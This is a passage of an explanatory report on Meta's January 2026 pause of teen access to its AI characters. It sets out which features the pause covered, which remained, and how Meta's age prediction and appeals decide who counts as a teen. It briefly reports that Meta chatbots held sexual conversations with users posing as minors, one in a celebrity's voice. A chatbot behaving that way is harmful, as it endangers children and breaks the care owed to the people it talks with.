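# Which Meta AI features the January 2026 teen pause covered and which it left running

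## Meta's AI characters and its Meta AI assistant

In January 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, announced that teenagers everywhere would lose access to its AI characters, chatbots that each have a name and personality. Teens kept access to the Meta AI assistant, a general-purpose chatbot in the same apps that answers questions and helps with tasks.

Meta presented the removal as a pause that would last until it finished a new version of the characters. It announced the pause in an update to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, a post by the head of Instagram and Meta's chief AI officer (Mosseri and Wang, 2025). The distinction between the characters and the assistant is less obvious than it sounds, because they have a good deal in common, including their underlying technology.

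### What a character consists of

A large language model is a program that has learned patterns from a vast amount of text and writes a reply by predicting one word after another. An AI character is a large language model with an added persona. Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024) shows that most of the persona is ordinary written text. The handbook is a guide to AI Studio, the tool people outside Meta used to make characters.

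The maker began with a template or a blank page and described who the character was and what it did. The software used that description to generate a name, a tagline and four candidate profile pictures, all of which the maker could change. Next came instructions on the character's behaviour, including its vocabulary, the length of its replies and the subjects it should refuse. One of Meta's examples was "a corny dad who uses lots of puns". The maker could also add sample exchanges for the character to imitate, a welcome message and a few suggested opening lines for users. Every character could produce images on request and store details that a user mentioned for use in later conversations. Web search was optional. The handbook has no step for choosing a spoken voice.

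Meta made the first characters itself. On 29 July 2024 it opened AI Studio in the United States, which let anyone there make one (Meta, 2024). The company's examples included a chef's guide to local dining customs, an adviser on camera lenses called What Lens Bro, a dog that issued positive affirmations and a talking stress ball. Instagram creators, meaning people who post for an audience, could also set up an AI "as an extension of themselves". It drew on their Instagram posts and answered routine messages from fans, and its replies were labelled as AI-written. Meta's AI Studio web page listed these creator AIs and "AI characters" under separate headings, though people made both with the same tool.

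Characters were available on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. Creators could keep a character private, share it with close friends or open it to everyone. Meta reviewed shared characters before they went live, but not private ones, which didn't need publishing. By late December 2024, people had made hundreds of thousands of characters, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Expects AI Characters to Generate and Share Social Media Content*, which drew on an interview in the Financial Times.

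"AI character" is a wide category because what these chatbots share is a persona, which can serve almost any purpose. The character What Lens Bro does a job that a general assistant could do just as well, while Meta suggested in its handbook making characters for people who wanted "a space to just vent or get support".

### The Meta AI assistant

Meta launched its assistant and its first AI characters in September 2023. Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) describes an assistant for WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram that could look up current information through Microsoft's Bing and generate images from written requests. People could message it one-on-one or bring it into a group chat. In Meta's example, friends who can't agree on a hiking trail ask the assistant for options.

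Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found the Meta AI assistant built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook and also available as a separate phone app, with companion-style versions offered alongside it. In the app and on the website, the assistant gives written answers, helps produce documents and holds voice conversations. Meta (2024) reported at its annual Connect conference that more than 400 million people were using the assistant each month by September 2024.

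The assistant is called Meta AI, after the product, and has no invented life story. Users do not choose it from a catalogue, and no outside maker writes its instructions. An early Meta help page, *About AIs on Instagram*, has separate entries for using Meta AI across the app and for viewing and following the profiles of AI characters.

Two newer Meta products, Muse Spark and Muse, are easy to confuse with the Meta AI assistant. Muse Spark is a language model, and Meta made version 1.1 available to consumers in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Meta makes Muse Spark 1.1 available to consumers, debuts new Facebook features*). Muse is a personal agent that holds conversations and helps with purchases. It launched in September 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches Muse personal AI*), more than seven months after Meta announced the teen pause.

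### One family of models

Meta's documents strongly suggest that its AI characters and its assistant run on the same technology. At launch, Meta explained in *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (2023) that it had built the custom models behind text features such as the assistant on Llama 2, its language model at the time. A longer companion document, *Building Generative AI Responsibly*, lists fictional characters and the assistant together as things people can chat with, and names Llama 2 as the basis for "new experiences chatting with AIs". Meta also wrote a single technical summary for its text-generating AIs, with no separate one for characters.

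That summary, Meta's *Generative AI System Card* (2023), describes how the system produces a reply. Automatic filters first check the user's message for harmful or offensive wording. The language model then writes a response word by word, which the system may refine or screen before the user sees it. If a filter flags the message or the response, the user may instead get a reply that Meta's staff wrote in advance. The process is the same whether the user is chatting with Meta AI or with an AI character, such as a basketball expert.

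The persona is given to the model as text. This text contains standing instructions, which the model receives along with the user's message and which affect how it interprets everything that follows. AI Studio gave makers a form for writing these instructions. The handbook calls this material "prompting", and none of its steps involve the maker retraining a model.

Memory and search do not clearly separate the assistant from the characters either. In 2023 Meta described all its AIs as able to carry details from one conversation into another. Search was a partial difference at launch, when the assistant and two of the characters, Bru and Perry, had more recent information than the other characters. Meta planned to extend search to many more characters, and by 2024 anyone making a character could switch it on.

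Sharing a model family doesn't mean the assistant and the characters used an identical model, and Meta may have tuned them differently. The company wrote in July 2024 that it had built AI Studio with Llama 3.1, and in August 2026 that it was moving existing characters to its "latest model infrastructure". Neither statement identifies the exact version that answered teens in either product in January 2026. Still, the most reasonable reading is that the two products differed mostly in instructions and presentation. If so, the pause removed names, faces and persona instructions but left teens with the same kind of model.

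### Celebrity personas, then celebrity voices

Meta launched its first 28 AI characters on 27 September 2023. Celebrities played some of them under invented names. Kendall Jenner appeared as Billie, a "ride-or-die companion", Tom Brady as a sports debater called Bru, and Paris Hilton as a detective called Amber. Meta wanted conversations with the characters to "feel like talking to familiar people". Fortune (2023) reported from the launch that they replied in text while an animated version of the celebrity's face rolled its eyes or laughed. At the event, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised spoken replies within a year.

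The arrangement confused people. Meta compared the celebrities to actors playing roles in a film, but Fortune (2023) reported that November, soon after the characters launched, that younger users might miss the distinction, as the child psychiatrist Elizabeth Adams had discovered. Critics quoted in the same article worried about lifelike bots blurring the real and the virtual for the millions of children on Meta's apps.

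The celebrity personas, which Meta controlled, lasted ten months. News of their cancellation broke at the end of July 2024, and Android Authority's *Meta AI celebrity chatbots have been exactly as popular as you'd expect* (2024), dated 31 July, attributed it to a lack of interest. The article counts 28 celebrity chatbots, but Meta's launch post counted 28 characters in all, only some of which had a celebrity's face. The timing suggests a change of plan more than a retreat from characters, since AI Studio, where the public could create their own, had opened two days earlier. Business Insider's *Meta scraps celebrity AI chatbots after less than a year* (2024) described the move as a shift of focus to AI Studio, and added that Meta had reportedly paid top creators as much as $5 million.

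Two months later, on 25 September 2024, Meta brought celebrities back as voices for its assistant. It announced that the assistant, which had answered only in text, could now speak, and that users could choose computer-generated voices or those of Awkwafina, Judi Dench, John Cena, Kristen Bell and Keegan-Michael Key. *To Boost Chatbot's Appeal, Meta Turns to Celeb Voices* (Dier, 2024) gives the date and the list. In its own recap of the event, Meta described the famous voices as arriving "soon", so they may have been released after the announcement. The voices were a setting on the assistant, not separate characters, although SFist (2024) called them "voice personalities". A user who picked Dench's voice was still talking to Meta AI, unlike a user who messaged Billie, a fictional person with Jenner's face.

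On 10 August 2026, Meta stopped letting users of any age create or edit characters in AI Studio so that it could concentrate on products that run on Muse Spark. Existing characters and chats stayed active.

### What teens could reach before the pause

Long before January 2026, Meta treated teenagers' accounts differently from adults'. Its main tool is the Teen Account, a set of restrictions it automatically applies to users aged 13 to 17. These limit who can contact a teen and what content the teen sees. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen any of them. Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health* reports that 97% of American 13- to 15-year-olds had kept the restrictions in place on Instagram. Meta also uses software to find teens who have registered as adults.

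Parental supervision is a separate, optional link between a parent's account and a teen's. For example, it lets the parent see whom the teen messages or limit time on Instagram to as little as 15 minutes a day. Supervision covered characters from the start. In 2023, Meta said it was adding a notice to parents the first time a supervised teen used its generative AI tools on Messenger, and a way for parents to see which AIs the teen chatted with.

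Meta began narrowing minors' choice of characters in August 2025, after press reports that its chatbots had held sexual conversations with users who claimed to be minors, and that an internal rulebook allowed romantic ones. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises the measures Meta took in response, which Meta called "temporary". Meta said it would train its chat models to avoid flirting with minors and to refer them to experts instead of discussing self-harm directly. It would also keep minors away from custom chatbots that other users had designed for sexual role play. Only this last measure limited which characters minors could open, and as described, it left every character not designed for sexual role play available.

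By October the rule looked much tighter. Mosseri and Wang wrote on 17 October 2025 that teens could interact only with "a limited group of AI characters", on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies, but not romance. Unlike the August block, this limit requires a character to be on an approved list before a teen can reach it. They listed it among protections already in force, but did not say when it had begun, how many characters were in the group or who had made them.

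In the same post, Meta promised to let parents turn off all one-on-one chats with characters. Parents would not be able to turn off the assistant. Ortutay (2025) highlighted this limit in an Associated Press report, *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*. Three months before the pause, Meta was already treating characters as optional for families and the assistant as something every teen should keep.

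If Meta's description was accurate, the pause changed less for teens than the size of the catalogue suggests. A 15-year-old with a correctly registered account lost access to a short list of characters, such as tutors, sports fans and hobby guides. The hundreds of thousands of other characters, including the romantic ones, were already supposed to be unavailable. A 15-year-old whom Meta took for an adult could use the full catalogue before the pause and could continue to use it afterwards for as long as the mistake lasted.

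## Which features the pause blocked and which stayed on

Meta announced the pause on Friday, 23 January 2026, in four paragraphs added above the October post by Mosseri and Wang. It published no list of affected features. Working out which features teenagers lost requires combining those paragraphs with a spokesperson's remarks to The Verge and Meta's help pages for parents and teens.

### The wording of the announcement

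The main sentence is short. Meta was "temporarily pausing teens' access to existing AI characters globally".

"Existing AI characters" covers every character available at the time, whoever made it. Meta's wording makes no exception for characters Meta made itself, although *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes the characters as chatbots that users create with Meta's tools. Because the pause applies only to existing characters, it doesn't extend to the new version Meta had started building.

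The pause applied "globally", with no staging by country, so it was wider than the rollout of new parental controls it interrupted. In October, Meta had planned to introduce those controls first on Instagram, in English, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. The pause also covered characters "across our apps", though Meta didn't name the apps.

Meta wrote that the pause would begin "in the coming weeks" but gave no date, so teens could presumably still open the characters on 23 January, the day the news came out.

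The pause was to last "until the updated experience is ready", and Meta alone decides when that is. The company didn't commit to an outside review or to a safety test that the new characters would have to pass. Oreskovic noted that it also didn't give a timeline.

Meta blocked its AI characters for users who had given a teen's birthday and for those who claimed to be adults but whom its age prediction software judged to be teens. Adults kept access while Meta developed a new version of the characters. According to *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters* (Peters, 2026), Meta spokesperson Sophie Vogel said the new version was for both adults and teens.

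According to the last paragraph of the update, teens could still use the assistant for "helpful information and educational opportunities", with default protections for their age. That phrase, which Meta had also used in October, describes a purpose but sets no limit on what teens may ask. Meta's help page for parents gives sample questions a teen might ask the assistant, about photosynthesis, an easy after-school snack, and how to comfort a friend whose siblings ignore him. These examples suggest that teens could still have personal conversations with the assistant.

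### What the help pages add

Meta described the block most clearly on the same help page, under a heading about restrictions for Teen Accounts. It wrote that teens "can only chat with Meta AI and not AI characters" and that it had removed "entry points to AI Studio and new chats with AIs" for users under 18. In June 2026, a note on the page gave its last update as seven weeks earlier, so this wording dates from April or May.

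Read strictly, the January update could have seemed to exempt creators' AI versions of themselves, because Meta had sometimes listed these separately from "AI characters". The page settles the question, since they can't be exempt if teens can chat only with Meta AI.

The most natural reading of Meta's wording is that teens can't continue old conversations, since it allows them to chat with nothing except Meta AI. The next sentence mentions removing "new chats", which by itself might suggest that a teen could continue a chat from the previous autumn. Meta doesn't explain whether teens can still read their old conversations.

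Many teens were probably unable to create AI characters well before the pause. In April 2025, reporters tried to open AI Studio on Instagram from several accounts registered to minors and got an error message, while adult accounts still worked. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* describes the test, which came days after the Wall Street Journal reported sexual conversations between Meta's chatbots and accounts posing as children. The test covered one app on one morning, and Meta didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, so it can't establish that the block lasted until January 2026. It does show that Meta could block minors from AI Studio and still let them talk to some characters, as it was doing in October 2025.

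The pause's coverage is least clear for WhatsApp. Characters were available there, and "across our apps" has no exception for it. But Meta can only enforce the pause where it knows or guesses a user's age. WhatsApp identifies accounts by phone number, and users may never have given a birthday. The help page covers Teen Accounts and supervision on Instagram, Messenger and Facebook, but not WhatsApp.

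Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) paraphrases the first affected group as people with teen accounts. Meta's own phrase, anyone who has given it a teen birthday, is broader and could cover a 15-year-old who once told Instagram her age and now opens a character on WhatsApp.

Meta could have enforced the pause on WhatsApp by using the birthday from a linked Instagram or Facebook account, estimating age from whatever WhatsApp activity it can analyse, or asking for a date of birth before letting someone open a character. It hasn't explained which of these methods it uses, if any. A teen whose WhatsApp account isn't linked to another Meta account seems the most likely to have kept access to the characters.

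### Voices, images, glasses and Muse

Meta left several features, including celebrity voices, out of both the January update and the help page's list of restrictions. The voices are part of the assistant, which stayed on, so teens presumably kept them wherever they had them before.

Meta had an obvious reason to address the voices, though. According to 404 Media, The Wall Street Journal had found a Meta chatbot using John Cena's voice in a graphic sexual scenario with a user who identified as a 14-year-old girl. Cena's voice is also among those on the assistant. During the newspaper's investigation, Meta sharply reduced the chatbots' ability to hold explicit audio conversations in celebrities' licensed voices, but it has not announced that it removed the voices themselves for teens.

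Teens also could no longer get images from characters, but Meta announced no change to the assistant's ability to make them. The closest rule is on a help page about local laws, where Meta tells users aged 13 to 18 in Tennessee and Puerto Rico that they can't share, like, remix or comment on "vibes", the short AI-made videos that people post in the Meta AI app. This implies that teens elsewhere can do these things, but it does not directly answer whether a teen can ask the assistant for a picture.

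The local-laws page is also some evidence that teens could use the separate Meta AI app, since Meta would have little need to tell them about particular limits in the app and on its website if they couldn't use either. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) provides firmer evidence. On 5 October 2026 Meta began letting supervising parents see which topics their teens had raised in that app, so teens were still using the assistant there more than eight months after the announcement.

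Meta's AI glasses let the wearer talk to the assistant aloud. The January update mentions "apps" but not glasses. If teens could reach a character through the glasses, the ban on chatting with anything except Meta AI ought to apply, but Meta hasn't said so.

Meta launched Muse, its personal agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026, after the pause began. People can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives no minimum age. It says "anyone can use" Muse without technical experience, but that is marketing language and does not show that Meta decided to admit teens.

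Muse also makes the boundary harder to draw because users can name their agent, create an avatar for it and customise how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). People chose much the same things when they made characters in AI Studio. Meta markets Muse as a way to get tasks done and doesn't call the customised agent an AI character. If teens can use Muse, they can again have a chatbot with a persona, under a different product name.

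### The features in one table

"Left on" in the table means Meta did not remove the feature for teens. "Not stated" means Meta did not make clear, in the announcement or on its later pages, whether the pause covered the feature.

| Feature | For teens after the pause | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Characters made by Meta | Blocked | Mosseri and Wang: all existing characters |
| Characters made by other users | Blocked | Mosseri and Wang; Meta, help page for parents |
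| AI versions of Instagram creators | Blocked | Meta, help page for parents: teens can chat only with Meta AI |
| Making a character in AI Studio | Blocked, on Instagram probably since April 2025 | Meta, help page for parents; 404 Media |
| Assistant in Instagram, Facebook and Messenger | Left on | Mosseri and Wang; Meta, help page for parents |
| Assistant in WhatsApp | Left on, though Meta did not name the app | Mosseri and Wang: the assistant stays available |
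| Assistant in the Meta AI app | Left on | Meta, help page on local laws; Hutchinson |
| Celebrity voices on the assistant | Not stated | No mention in Mosseri and Wang |
| Image generation by the assistant | Not stated | Meta, help page on local laws, covers only shared "vibes" |
| AI glasses | Not stated | Mosseri and Wang refer only to "apps" |
| Muse agent, launched September 2026 | Not stated | No age limit in Meta's launch post |

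### Five things a 15-year-old might try

Take a 15-year-old in the United States in late May 2026 who gave Instagram her real birthday. Suppose she tries the following.

1. **She looks for a character that talks about football and tries to start a chat.** She can't. Meta has removed new chats with characters for users under 18. The previous autumn this might have worked, because sport was one of the approved subjects.
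2. **She returns to a conversation she began in November with a character that helped with homework.** She can't send it another message. She may or may not be able to reread the old ones.
3. **She tries to make a character of her own.** The links to AI Studio are gone from her app. If a friend sends her a direct link, she will probably see something like the message that reporters' test accounts got in 2025, that the page "isn't available".
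4. **She asks the assistant how plants photosynthesise on a dark forest floor.** It answers. If one of her parents supervises the account, "Academics" will appear in the list of topics the parent can see, but her question won't.
5. **She asks the assistant to talk to her like a gruff football coach.** Meta has published no rule against this. Its help page rules out romantic and sexual conversations with teens, along with some other sensitive subjects, and a grumpy coach is none of those. The assistant will probably play along.

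The fifth request would work because a character's persona is mostly written instructions, which a teenager can also type. The pause removed Meta's ready-made personas but still let her ask for an improvised one. Her coach would have no profile or picture, and she would have to think of it herself instead of finding it in a catalogue. Those differences may considerably affect how attached someone becomes.

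If she had told Instagram she was 19, the first three answers would depend on whether Meta's software had detected her real age.

### The parental controls that the pause replaced

Before the pause, Meta had planned to let parents decide which characters, if any, their teens could chat with. In October 2025, Mosseri and Wang promised parents a switch to turn off all one-on-one chats with characters and a way to block individual ones. Parents would also get information about the topics their teens discussed with characters and with the assistant. Meta expected to begin releasing these controls on Instagram early in 2026.

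Neither the switch nor the blocking tool had launched when Meta announced the pause, but some reports suggested otherwise. Data Phoenix reported that Meta "had launched parental controls" in October. Engadget corrected its article a little over two hours after Meta's update to clarify that the controls had not yet rolled out.

A reporter who relied on the summary at the top of Meta's October post could easily have mistaken planned controls for released ones. Meta wrote there that "we're introducing" ways for parents to turn off the chats. Mosseri and Wang called these "updates we plan to make" only further down, where they explained that the company was still building them.

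In January Meta moved its promise of parental controls to the new characters. In the statement Peters quoted, Vogel said the company didn't want to build the controls twice, once for characters it was about to replace and again for the new ones. That is a sensible reason to delay the controls, but it doesn't explain why teens had to lose the characters in the meantime. They had been using the approved characters without a parental switch since at least October, and Meta could have let that continue. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the announcement came days before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over harm to children.

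The promised parental switch would have left characters on unless a parent turned them off, which required setting up supervision tools. The pause applies even to teens whose families never set up those tools. It also removes access to characters altogether, while the switch applied only to one-on-one chats.

The pause also removed characters that families were happy with. A parent who thinks a maths tutor with a silly name is harmless cannot turn it back on. Under the October plan, that parent could have kept the tutor and blocked other characters.

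In April 2026 Meta delivered a reduced version of one part of its October plan. It began showing supervising parents the topics their teens had raised with the assistant on Facebook, Messenger and Instagram, starting in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Brazil, and planned to reach other countries within weeks. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) presents this as fulfilling the October announcement. The post leaves out the other half of that promise, the topics teens discussed with characters, and doesn't mention the switch or the blocking tool. That month The American Bazaar (2026) described the more direct controls as something Meta "had also been exploring".

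### The planned new characters

Meta has published very little about the new characters whose release is supposed to end the pause. Most of what the public knows comes from remarks the company made to TechCrunch in January, which other outlets repeated. According to Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, the new characters will give age-appropriate answers and stick to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies. They will also come with parental controls.

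The approved characters that teens already had covered the same subjects. Age-appropriate answers aren't new either, because by the time of the pause Meta had begun applying its 13+ setting, a content standard inspired by film ratings, to all its AI features for teens.

| | Characters teens had in October 2025 | Planned new characters |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Education, sports, hobbies | Education, sport, hobbies |
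| Standard for replies | Inspired by film ratings for ages 13 and over | "Age-appropriate" |
| Parental switch and blocking | Promised, never released | Promised at launch |
| Intended users | Teens, from a limited group of characters | Adults and teens, perhaps with a special version for teens |

Going by Meta's account, the main difference a family would notice is the parental controls. The new characters might also differ in ways Meta hasn't described. For example, a newer language model might follow its instructions more reliably, or Meta might change how the characters remember users and how often they prompt them to come back. Characters that cover the same subjects can still behave very differently in a long conversation. But the published subject list gives no reason to expect the new characters to be safer than the ones Meta removed.

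The reports disagree about who the new characters are for. Diallo and Oreskovic wrote of characters made specially for teens, while Vogel described a new generation of characters for everyone. Both accounts could be true if Meta builds one system and gives teens a restricted selection from it, as it did before. Vogel also said the controls would come when the new version "is available for teens", so Meta could release it to adults first.

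### Whether the pause still holds

Meta never announced the day teens lost access. The best evidence that they did is the help page, which describes the removal as already in effect. The block therefore began between 23 January and the page's revision in April or May 2026. This evidence comes from Meta itself, and no outside group appears to have published a test using accounts registered to teens that would confirm the block or show how evenly it worked across apps.

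There is no sign that Meta had relaunched AI characters for teens by early December 2026. On 26 August, Meta announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia, and published a list of protections for users under 18 on Instagram and Facebook. The list includes a two-hour daily limit and a block on using the apps between midnight and 6 a.m., but nothing about AI characters (Meta, 2026). In October, Meta extended parental supervision to the Meta AI app, but only for conversations with the assistant.

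In late October Meta released Waddle World, an app in which children raise a virtual pet. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches two new AI apps, including one aimed at kids*, compared it to a Tamagotchi. The app is separate from Meta's AI characters, and Meta did not introduce it as their missing new version.

The pause is very probably still in force, although Meta has not confirmed this since the help page. Meta did not mention the return of characters in any of these announcements. One such omission would prove little, but together they make an unannounced relaunch unlikely. Meta has tied the return of characters to parental controls that it would have to explain to parents before they could use them, and it has publicised much smaller additions to those tools.

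Meta's plans for characters became less clear in August 2026, when it ended character-making in AI Studio for users of all ages without setting a date for the new characters it had promised in January. The August agreement, as Meta summarised it, doesn't require the company to keep characters away from teens. Meta can largely decide whether and when characters return, subject to other laws.

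## How Meta decides which accounts count as teens'

The pause applies to a teenager only if Meta treats her account as a teen's, either because of the birthday she gave or because its age prediction software flags that birthday as likely false.

### The stated birthday

The first method relies on the birthdate the user enters. Until August 2026, Meta let people attest to their own birthdate when they signed up, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group. Meta's *How Do We Know Someone Is Old Enough to Use Our Apps?* (2021) explains that a birthday given on Facebook also applies to a linked Instagram account, so a teen who gave their real age on one app can't easily claim to be 21 on the other.

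According to Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026), anyone who tries to change their birthday from under 18 to over 18 must first show ID or pass a facial age estimate by Yoti. Yoti is an outside company whose software estimates age from a selfie.

If a 15-year-old opens a new, unlinked account and enters 2001 as her birth year, she avoids both obstacles because Meta has no earlier birth date to compare it with. Meta can then identify her as a teen only through age prediction.

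### How age prediction works

The software estimates age from information on people's accounts. In 2021 Meta's examples were birthday greetings that mention an age, such as "Happy 21st Bday!". Meta (2022) also listed the account's creation date and how its owner interacts with other profiles and posts, since people of similar ages tend to respond to similar things.

By May 2026 Meta was also using AI to read entire profiles, including bios, captions and comments, for clues to a user's age, such as a school grade. In some countries it scanned photos and videos for visual signs of age. Meta presented these techniques as ways to find children under 13, whom it bars from Instagram and Facebook, but Particle.news' *Meta Confronts Sweeping Child‑Safety Demands in New Mexico* described them as a way to spot older teens with false ages too. Meta says the scanning is not facial recognition, and in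 July it corrected its post to add that the software uses no biometric data.

The model learns from these signals to judge whether an account holder is an adult or a teen. To test the model, Meta has staff review material that strongly suggests someone's age, such as birthday posts with the identifying details removed. If most of the accounts in the test contain a readable birthday post, a good score is probably weak evidence that the model can identify teens who never mention their age, and teens passing as adults have a reason to avoid mentioning it.

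The result is still an estimate. According to Fortune (2026), AI can often judge someone's age accurately but can't verify a birth date. This matters most near the cut-off. A girl a month short of 18 would behave online much like one who turned 18 last month, but Meta's rule gives characters only to the older girl.

When the software classifies an account as a teen's, Meta moves it into Teen Account settings without waiting for the user to agree, and the user loses access to the AI characters.

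Parents can also correct a teen's age. In May 2026 Meta began notifying parents in the United States about how to check and confirm the ages their teens had given.

### A global pause with uneven detection

The pause Meta announced was worldwide, but at the time Meta was moving suspected teens into Teen Accounts on Instagram in only four countries. It began testing this in the United States in April 2025 and extended it to Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia later that year. In May 2026, it added the European Union and Brazil, along with Facebook in the United States.

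The worldwide expansion on Instagram came only on 9 November 2026, according to Umeh's *Meta turns to AI to identify teens who misrepresent their age* (2026). Newzroom dot Africa (2026) reports in *Meta uses AI to place millions of teens in age-appropriate Instagram accounts* that the company plans to bring the same approach to more of Facebook and then to Threads, its text-based social network.

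A 16-year-old in Lagos who had registered as 21 may well have kept access to Meta's AI characters for most of 2026. Meta could have used its age prediction in Nigeria to block the characters without changing any other settings, but it never said it did.

New accounts are hard to classify in every country because they give the age-prediction software little activity to analyse. If logged-out visitors can open a character, neither the stated birthday nor age prediction would stop a teen from doing so, because these visitors have supplied no birthday or activity history.

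### Appeals by wrongly flagged adults

When the US test began, users whom Meta's software suspected of being teens could change their settings and keep an adult account, according to Engadget's *Meta is using its AI age-detection tech to shuffle more young users*. Adults could therefore correct a mistake easily, but if Meta asked for no proof of age at that point, correctly flagged teens could have done the same.

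By the time Meta expanded its AI age checks to Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, an appeal required evidence. Users submit a selfie or an ID through Yoti from inside the app, according to Particle.news' *Instagram Expands AI Age Checks to Auto-Move Suspected Teens Into Teen Accounts*. Meta promises to delete IDs within 30 days, but Fortune noted that many people are uncomfortable giving a large technology company their driver's licence or passport. An adult can try the selfie instead, but one who refuses both will presumably stay in a Teen Account without access to AI characters.

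The selfie check also makes errors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested age estimation software in 2024 and found that performance varied with image quality, age, sex and country of birth. The check might therefore wrongly reject an appeal from a 20-year-old who looks young or accept one from a 16-year-old who looks older.

### Missing accuracy figures

Meta has published no error rates for its age prediction. eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* lists other missing information, including a breakdown by demographic group, accuracy figures for ages near 18, and a clear explanation of whether a person reviews a flagged account before Meta restricts it. eWeek offers the NIST results as the nearest reference point, but they are a poor substitute because they are more relevant to the selfie used in an appeal than to software that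 analyzes someone's posts and contacts.

Meta counted at least 54 million active Teen Accounts in April 2025, according to its *Working With Parents and New Technology to Enroll More Teens* (2025). By May 2026, its age prediction software had placed "millions of accounts" in teen settings in the first four countries. Neither number measures how many teens the software missed or how many of the accounts it moved belonged to adults.

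Meta's August 2026 agreement with 52 attorneys general should eventually produce better evidence. A federal judge signed it on 26 August and it took effect the next day, according to PPC Land (2026). Within a year, Meta must use some method to check the age of every Instagram and Facebook user in the participating states and territories. The agreement limits the share of minors that each method may misclassify as adults, and the limits are stricter for methods licensed from other companies than for Meta's own.

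| Type of method | Deadline | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own | August 2027 | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own | August 2028 | 5% | 10% |
| Licensed from another company | August 2027 | 3% | 10% |

These upper limits apply to future performance, so they don't show how well the software worked during the pause. They also exclude cases in which a minor tricks the method, presumably by showing it someone else's face, for example. Meta must test its methods every year, and ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* reports that the agreement provides for an independent auditor.

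EFF points out that the agreement has no matching limit on adults wrongly classed as minors, so Meta can easily meet its targets by flagging more people of every age. Adults who are misclassified can appeal and have a right to a timely decision and an explanation. EFF also objects to the whole arrangement because it subjects adults to age estimation and threatens their privacy and anonymity.

For the agreement's purposes, Meta must treat a new user as a teen if it hasn't assessed their age after 14 days, although someone who claims to be an adult gets a separately defined set of protections. Meta's summary of the agreement doesn't mention AI characters, so an unassessed user might still be able to open them.

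### An illustrative example

The real error rates are unknown, so this example uses invented numbers to show how the errors add up. Suppose 1,000,000 accounts are registered with an adult's age, but 50,000 of them belong to teens. Suppose also that the software catches 80% of those teens and wrongly flags 2% of the adults.

The software then restricts 40,000 of the 50,000 teens and misses the other 10,000. It also restricts 19,000 of the 950,000 adults, or 2%. Adults so outnumber teens in this group that they hold almost a third of the 59,000 restricted accounts, even though the software is right about 98% of them.

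Meta could catch more teens by acting on weaker suspicion, but would also flag more adults. The second row below shows a hypothetical looser setting that catches 90% of the teens and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

| Setting (illustrative) | Teens restricted | Teens missed | Adults restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of teens, flags 2% of adults | 40,000 | 10,000 | 19,000 |
| Catches 90% of teens, flags 5% of adults | 45,000 | 5,000 | 47,500 |

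The looser setting halves the number of missed teens but restricts more adults than teens. Whether it is the better choice depends on how much the characters harm teens who keep access to them and how much trouble an appeal causes adults.

Software that missed 20% of teens would exceed the agreement's limits. If the 50,000 teens were split evenly between the two age bands, the August 2027 ceilings for Meta's own methods would let the software miss 5,250 of them. The actual number missed could be higher, because teens who lie about their age may be harder to detect than the minors in a test.

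The 10,000 missed teens in the first row keep the characters and also get the assistant that Meta intends for adults, because Meta uses the same classification to decide who gets the teen version, with its 13+ setting. The 19,000 adults wrongly classified as teens lose the characters and are limited to the teen version of the assistant until they win an appeal.

### The New Mexico court's ruling on age

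New Mexico sued Meta over harm to children and asked the court to require much stronger age checks. According to Particle.news, the state wanted age verification that was 99% accurate. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court declined to order it in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* of 6 August 2026, even though Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid agreed with the state about why age matters.

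Biedscheid called age verification "the key to making Meta's platforms safe for adolescents". Meta needs substantial certainty that users are over 13 before it lets them have accounts, and that they are over 18 before it lifts the restrictions on teens. Otherwise adults can pose as teenagers to contact teens, and younger children can pass as older ones.

The main legal obstacle was the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 federal law. It forbids companies from knowingly collecting personal information from children under 13 without notifying their parents and getting their consent, and its rules count passive online tracking as collection. Biedscheid concluded that the court could not order Meta to ask children for personal data or track them, even to check their age. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, had announced in early 2026 that it would tolerate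 some data collection for age checks, but Biedscheid gave this little weight because the commission could reverse that policy.

One practical objection was that the court had authority over Meta but not over app stores, phone companies or rival platforms. Biedscheid expected heavy checks on Meta alone to push young users elsewhere. Meta also wants app stores to verify age, a request it repeated in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026).

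Most of these difficulties concern children around 13, who rarely have ID or a long record of transactions. Biedscheid thought the ages of users near 18 were much easier to establish, because their online activity, purchases and identity documents would let Meta determine their age or let them prove it with little effort. The pause applies to users under 18, so by the court's reasoning Meta has less excuse for mistakes about who may use the characters than about who may have an account.

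The court adopted Meta's own proposals on age, which Biedscheid described as "far from ideal or sufficient". Among other things, Meta must:

- improve its age models by adding further signals, and try to build a dedicated model for under-13s within two years
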